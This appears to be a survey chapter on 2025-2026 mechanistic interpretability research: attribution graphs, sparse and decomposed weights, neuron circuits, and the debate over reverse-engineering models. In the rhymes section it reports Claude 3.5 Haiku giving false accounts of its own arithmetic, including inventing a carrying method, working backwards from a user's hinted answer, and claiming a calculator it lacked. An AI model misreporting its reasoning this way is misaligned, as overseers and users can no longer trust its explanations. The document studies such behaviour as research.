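Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it both works out the state before the capital and uses a memorised link between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin".

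When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. In the original prompt, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. Later parts of the model must be using the state to find the capital. Some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activations, which suggests they fitted the mechanism less well.

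"Texas" is the kind of meaningful intermediate step that pure memorisation lacks. It joins two lookups, from city to state and from state to capital. The graph explains how the lookups connect, but not how either one works. An edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" shows only that one activates the other, which is close to restating the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

The same gap appears in the 18-layer model's graph for Michael Jordan's sport. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from Jordan's name to basketball, much as Chughtai and colleagues had found in Pythia. But the group of features for Jordan's name includes a feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that a complex set of mechanisms supplies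 the information about him, as the Google DeepMind team had found when it studied athletes.

### Rhymes, unknown names and misleading explanations

Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point made the next line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

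Another graph helps explain why Haiku declines to name the sport of Michael Batkin, an invented person. In conversations with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model could not give a correct answer. This account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan.

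Haiku's explanations of its own arithmetic can be wrong too. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the approximate size of the sum on one path and works out the last digit on another, using features for the combination of a 6 and a 9. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. In another case, a user asked for help with a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5 next, and the graph showed that it worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. Without the hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for that answer showed no sign of a real calculation, though it could have been incomplete.

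### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common those mechanisms are. Even successful graphs take an hour or two to understand, and longer to validate.

Part of the problem is the size of the errors. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent for the best transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku's. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace a path back through them. In one example graph from the smaller model, researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and scrambled letters, Haiku refused.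 Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, its graphs also fail to explain why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows "Sally" features promoting the word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that name. Researchers had already explained this for two-layer models in 2021. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph shows the letter being copied to the output, but not how the model determined that B was the right option.

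### Explaining where attention looks

Kamath and colleagues addressed this gap in July 2025. If sparse autoencoders have broken the residual stream into features at both tokens, an attention score, the product of a query and a key, becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

Here q_i is the activation of feature i at the current token, k_j is the activation of feature j at the token the head might attend to, and u_i and v_j are the features' directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to that token.

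For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of Haiku's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They could get this effect with fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating. Haiku therefore repeats a name only partly through the literal matching found in the two-layer models.

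On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature at the right option and adding it at a wrong one changed the model's choice, which confirmed a mechanism that could only be inferred from the earlier graphs.

The new graphs use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. The sum also explains only one attention score at a time. Because the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of the others, a full explanation has to cover why the head gave the other tokens less attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also explains attention scores, but it does so by finding small sets of directions in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B and calculating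 how much each contributes to the scores.

### Replications on open models

*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library for making attribution graphs. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with co-authors from five organisations, reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The graphs generally made sense but had missing pieces, and the small models' behaviours were less striking than Haiku's. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested circuit tracing on the greater-than task in GPT-2. The results supported the method but suggested that transcoders may divide up a mechanism differently from the model.

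One experiment in the joint report shows that a substitute model can match the original's outputs more closely without explaining them better. The researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions, and the KL divergence from the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence they could trace back to the prompt through features also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

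### Labelling graphs automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated it with GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate it, sorts the descriptions into groups, and then merges or removes groups that aren't useful. This costs 3 to 61 cents per graph.

The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones using 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out its members.

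| Grouping | Found the group's feature among ten | Identified texts that activate the group |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

These scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it is the right unit for explaining the answer. A test on 100 questions like the Dallas one came closer to measuring the second. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two, and in the remaining one the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely, which is evidence that Gemma uses them. This evidence matters because GPT-5 mini presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas and could have read the expected step into the graph.

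Open-ended search was less productive. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model choose ten, and found two of them interesting. In one of these, river features were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt mentioned no water. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

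### One prompt and the whole network

Even if graphs took less effort to produce, each would still describe a single run, which can leave out important parts of the network. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the AND neuron is inactive on the input (0,1), so a graph of active features contains only the count neuron. A network with no AND neuron would give the same graph, even though it gets (1,1) wrong. Similarly, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Jordan with one about Batkin to discover that familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features.

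Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint report calls the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because a model may use different features for what looks like the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Transcoders may also break up patterns that span many prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found numbers arranged on a helix, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for different combinations of digits.

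A graph also depends on which output it explains. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs back from probes for concepts such as toxicity instead of from the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity graph cut the average probe score from 103 to 41 without changing any next token. Ablating those found only in the next-token graph changed every next token but left the score at 102. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed a quarter of the next tokens. A graph that explains why a model wrote a harmless word may therefore omit the features it used to recognise an insult in the same prompt.

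The weights between transcoder features offer a possible way to describe the whole network, since the part that runs directly along the residual stream is the same for every prompt. But with millions of features sharing that stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by adjusting each weight from feature i to feature j:

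adjusted weight = weight × average(a_i a_j) / average(a_j)

Here a_i and a_j are the features' activations, and the averages cover many texts. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes accidental connections, but it also removes a real one if feature i always prevents feature j from activating. The connections that suppress "can't answer" features work this way, so an adjusted map could understate them or leave them out. The unadjusted weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at features active on two-digit addition, and most of those connections made sense.

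## 2025-2026: Sparse weights, decomposed weights and a return to neurons

A network's weights are the same on every prompt, so a circuit read directly from them would describe the network in general, not just a single run. Olah and colleagues read such circuits for curve detectors in 2020, but each weight in a language model seemed to serve many purposes at once, so researchers turned to learned dictionaries. From late 2025, several groups tried to find circuits without a dictionary. Some trained new models with very few nonzero weights, some split an existing model's weights into simpler pieces, and others returned to neurons, arguing that they had been interpretable all along.

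### Training a model with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In an ordinary, or dense, model, every MLP neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few dimensions. Having so few connections makes a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

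After each training update, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough.

They then looked for circuits in 20 small tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. To prune the network, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation. Switching a node off fixes its activation at the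 average over the training text.

At any given loss, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Quotation marks and brackets

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

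1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds. The "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type to the last token. A positive number raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative number raises the logit of a single one.

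The published diagram shows every node and edge in the circuit, which nobody had done before for a behaviour of a trained language model with its MLPs included. But the circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so the diagram fully explains how the model does the task but not everything the nodes do.

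In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two. A detector responds to each opening bracket, and one head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A later head calls for two closing brackets only if the average is above a threshold. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show why this is a poor way to count:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
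|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists and stray brackets would both cause the model to make mistakes, and tests confirmed both predictions. Long lists also caused mistakes in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability, so the flaw is not a side effect of sparse training. The successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than a faithfulness score, because few people would guess from a model's outputs that it counts brackets by taking an average.

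In a circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, one head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its value. A later head matches the name when it comes up again and retrieves the value. Induction heads find repeated names in much the same way, although these models were trained very differently.

The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, partly on removing leftover nodes by hand. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

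### What sparsity costs

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a given size, sparser models are also worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it does not expect the method to reach the most capable models.

To partly get around this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Two edits to one four-layer model are only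 weak evidence that dense models work in the same way.

The circuits may also be unfaithful to the model's computation. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation cannot fully establish faithfulness and that some form of causal scrubbing will be necessary. Drori repeated their set-up in 2026 and found that the resulting circuits can be small and readable but still unfaithful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, cite this result as a warning against judging such models only by their loss and the size of their circuits.

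### One weight at a time

If sparse training works as intended, it should be possible to interpret single weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this automatically. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not:

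- recovery = share of the damage that restoring the weight undoes
- score = the smaller of (recovery where the rule applies) and (1 − recovery elsewhere)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 and ablating the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the recovery there is 0.1, and the rule scores 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all tokens. The researchers then repeated the test on text that Gemini had not seen.

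| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Some of the rules are also specific. For one neuron that responds to numbers, the rules for its nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no rule that worked reliably. This may partly reflect the test, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning, and the pass rate changed by up to 30 percentage points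 when a different language model wrote them. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

### Splitting ordinary weights into components

A dense model's weights might be unreadable because each one is a sum of several mechanisms' weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to undo the sum. They trained an ordinary four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into parameter components. Each component c reads one direction v_c from its input x and writes along one direction u_c:

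- W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ
- output of component c = (v_c · x) u_c

A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so mechanisms that overlap in the same weights can still have a component each. (The researchers call these pieces subcomponents, because a full mechanism may span several matrices, but they mostly studied them one at a time.) They trained the components to meet four requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
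2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. The components that the model needs produce the right output whatever happens to the others.
4. Each component is simple. Without this requirement, the whole network would count as a single component.

A second network estimates, for each token, how much the model needs each component. Training aims for low estimates, to meet the second requirement, but also for an output that does not change when all components with low estimates are ablated. This makes modularity a training goal, and the researchers state that they assume networks are modular. The method would find nothing in a network that used all of its mechanisms on every input.

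### Why the ablations are adversarial

Most circuit methods ablate all the components outside the circuit at once, which is a weaker test than the third requirement. Suppose one component contributes 1 to an output and two others contribute 5 and −5. Ablating the last two together leaves the output at 1, so both look unnecessary. Ablating only one of them changes the output to 6 or −4. The model reaches the right answer partly because these two components cancel, so an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

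The stricter requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for each training text, invented to produce the right output on that text and declared the only one the model needs there. It would not explain how the network works. It fails the stricter requirement because components invented for other texts can be switched back on in any combination, which will spoil the output.

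Nobody can test every combination of thousands of components, so Bushnaq and colleagues ablated some combinations at random and used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones, including partial ablations. They ended up with about 10,000 active components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

Unlike dictionary features, the components did not split when the researchers allowed more of them. Between 6,500 and 7,000 components were in regular use at every limit tested, from half the usual number to four times it, whereas transcoders used nearly every feature they were allowed. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends less on the researcher's arbitrary choice of limit.

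The components also span multiple attention heads. In layer 1, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and several others do so to some extent. When the team removed the interaction between one query component and one key component, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all of these heads. A circuit diagram that used whole heads as nodes would split this mechanism across several nodes.

The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the components that the model supposedly needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as after 12 per cent of its training. The third requirement also holds only against a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40. The researchers don't know how much robustness to demand, because a strong enough adversary can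 exploit random noise in parts of the network that normally hardly matter.

### Six components or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction twice, with and without an adversary:

| Pruning method | Components kept | Probability of "her" with the rest ablated | Same, under adversarial ablation |
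|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-component circuit is easy to interpret. Four components carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost" through attention in layer 3. The other two detect the verb and promote a pronoun. Ablating the last of the four from the full model changed its top answer to "his", so the pathway matters there too.

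This small circuit scores better on the usual measure than the model it came from, which is suspicious. It leaves out whatever the model uses to suppress competing predictions, and adversarial ablation brings those predictions back. Bushnaq and colleagues think a large share of published circuits have the same fault, because most researchers prune without an adversary. They did not try to explain all 150 components. That number might be too high if the adversary used combinations that never arise in practice, but a probability of 0.443 suggests that even the larger circuit has gaps.

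The circuits for different prompts overlap. For "The prince lost his crown", the adversarial method kept 160 components, and 95 of them were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. The small prince circuit also predicts "his" when run on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default.

If a component has a clear function, it should be possible to change that function by hand. The team chose a component in the layer 2 MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the output direction for the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

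For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples caused less unwanted change than the hand edit. One trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons, but not in text generally. The researchers picked this task because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons, so the edit shows that they read one component correctly, but it does not show that hand editing is generally practical.

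### Weights that do harm

Accidental connections between features that share the residual stream, called interference weights, also make it harder to read circuits from weights. Ameisen and colleagues had encountered these connections and used attribution graphs partly to avoid them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) called them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining whole models.

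In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic found such weights in a trained language model with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The model correctly predicted "E" after reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN". But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight worsens every prediction it influences.

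The team rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They then measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much ablating it raises the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was large, but it was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN" because other paths outweighed its contribution.

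Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing interference this way makes individual connections much easier to read, but many connections remain. In a sample of the weights, nearly half were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same network would need fewer connections with better ones. They also expect interference in the connections between parameter components.

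### Circuits made of neurons

The remaining option is to use the network's own neurons as units. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that neurons were not natural units for human understanding, and most later circuits used learned features instead. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that the comparison behind this choice had been unfair.

Earlier researchers had often compared features with the individual dimensions of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes the activations of all the layer's neurons. Like the dimensions of the residual stream, these have no particular reason to be meaningful. Each neuron, however, applies a nonlinear function separately, which favors computation that lines up with single neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

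The other problem was attribution, because multiplying an input by its gradient can misestimate the effect of removing it. Llama's MLP layers, for example, use the function x × σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the function equals 1.76, so setting x to 0 would remove 1.76, but multiplying x by the gradient gives 2.18. A method called RelP holds σ(x) at its current value, 0.88, and multiplies x by that, which gives 1.76. It treats attention weights and normalisation similarly, and it needs one backward pass where integrated gradients took ten.

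With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. Neurons therefore did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, without any error nodes. The number of connections was harder to reduce. When Arora and colleagues also removed edges, they had to keep about 100,000 to get above 80 per cent faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

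They also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama. Their method traced the answer "Austin" to 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

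The agreement with the earlier graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku is striking because the model and the type of node were both different. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and discarded more than 90% of the neurons. The interventions are much better evidence than the labels, some of which fit only loosely: one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

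### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition from the beginning. The most influential example was a car neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to pass its feature to a set of dog neurons. Storing the car feature in dog neurons would make sense only if later neurons recovered it. Cammarata says that none do, and that the connections were ordinary generalisation. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

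InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed hopeless, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where larger versions had neurons for different kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

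Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

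A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as a single job.

Measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) support parts of this argument. The team, which includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single function, or one function that mattered far more than the rest.

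The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a description as loose as "ships" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from most other writing. For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. Using the descriptions, the agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do from a vague description.

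### Readable neurons and superposition

One possible objection is that the notion of a job could become too broad. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because one grew out of the other, then almost any mixture might count, given a suitable history. Cammarata has an answer, because recursive generalisation makes the testable claim that each new meaning should appear next to an existing one during training. That would explain why a neuron has its meanings, but someone reading a circuit would still have to work out which one was active on a given prompt. Tigges and colleagues deal with this by studying how a neuron's connections differ between contexts, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

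Polysemanticity is distinct from superposition. The informal note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways to have one without the other. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. Cammarata is therefore right that a neuron with several meanings is weak evidence for superposition. A neuron with one clear meaning is also weak evidence against it, because the network could represent other features as combinations of such neurons.

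Two earlier findings suggest that this happens. The extra curve detectors that Gorton found spread across several neurons in InceptionV1 were in an early layer, so an overflow in the last layers can't explain them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" that Turner and colleagues reported before Cammarata's essay runs directly from an input token to an output token. It involves no neuron or learned dictionary, so cleaner neurons would not remove it. Superposition in the residual stream looks well established, even if Cammarata is right about most neurons.

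The 2.9 per cent figure also needs care, because a small change in loss can reflect a lot of learning. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, random ablations raised the loss by 4.8 per cent, to its level after 27 per cent of training. The two models are too different for a direct conversion, but the small figure for Qwen does not show that its weak activations do almost nothing.

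They could matter most for memorised facts. A fact about a minor athlete affects very few tokens, so a model could lose thousands of such facts with little change in its average loss. If many neurons each contribute a little to recalling a fact, as the five MLP layers in Pythia seemed to do, those contributions might be among the 92.2 per cent. Asking Qwen about obscure people before and after the ablation would test this more directly than measuring its loss on ordinary text.

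## 2025-2026: The dispute over whether full reverse-engineering is worth pursuing

Sparse models, parameter components and circuits made of neurons each explained some behaviours well, but none came close to explaining a whole language model. Meanwhile, researchers argued about whether full explanation was still worth pursuing. The field is small, so the argument affects much of it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed course.

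### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the atmosphere.

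Their main argument is that advanced models are too large to be captured in an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If so short a text could capture what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. Shortening the explanation also tends to remove the exceptions, and the danger often lies in how a system responds to unusual cases.

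This argument is strong against a short account of an entire model but weak against short accounts of single behaviours. Gao and colleagues needed only nine edges to explain how their sparse model closes a quotation. Their bracket circuit also predicted unusual cases in which the model would fail, which Hendrycks and Hiscott would not expect of a simplified explanation. But a full explanation of a large model would probably require too many such accounts for anyone to read, since Turner and colleagues' results implied tens of millions of useful connections in a model with one layer.

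Hendrycks and Hiscott also list the field's past failures. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Rai and colleagues later found the same weakness in many other circuits. Some of the other failures on the list involve heat maps, which don't trace circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, without working out how the network computes them.

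### Are there concepts that people can't understand?

Supporters of reverse-engineering also rely on an unproved assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned to explain the world, provided its explanations belong to a suitable complexity class. The weak version holds that, under the same condition, people can understand most of what is important.

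The principle would fail if networks depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which networks use but no amount of translation could make comprehensible to a person. An unfamiliar concept doesn't count as alien if someone could learn it with enough time, good explanations and aids such as written notes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak version necessary for the field to succeed, but they offer no argument that it is true. They also leave the "class of complexity" undefined, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle.

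Researchers worked out how the modular addition network uses waves to add, even though nobody had designed it to do so. This is encouraging, but they already knew the mathematics. The athlete study shows a different way for an explanation to fail. A neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of athletes can only be described by a long list of names, and the difficulty doesn't come from a concept unfamiliar to humans. The principle is about networks that generalise, so it could be true and still not help explain memorised facts.

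It is also hard to measure whether researchers understand most of a model. Even if they could explain 99 per cent of the variation in its activations, the remaining 1 per cent could include the mechanism that makes the model deceive its users.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

An explanation that people could understand might still be too hard to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so no computer could test them all. A better search method might avoid testing most of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied when such a method exists for multi-layer perceptrons, the ordinary layered networks that a transformer's MLP layers are named after.

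Many questions about circuits have been proved intractable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them quickly for every network. The proofs assume, as most theorists do, that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve (P ≠ NP). Many questions remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, but some more modest ones are tractable.

Finding a circuit that fails when any single part is removed is much easier than finding the smallest circuit, and the two can differ. Suppose part A is enough to produce a behaviour, and parts B and C together are also enough. A search that deletes A first can't then delete B or C without losing the behaviour, so it stops with a two-part circuit even though a one-part circuit exists.

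| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does this circuit match the model on these prompts? | Easy, with one run per prompt |
| Which circuit fails if any single part goes? | Easy, with at most 10,440 tests for 144 heads |
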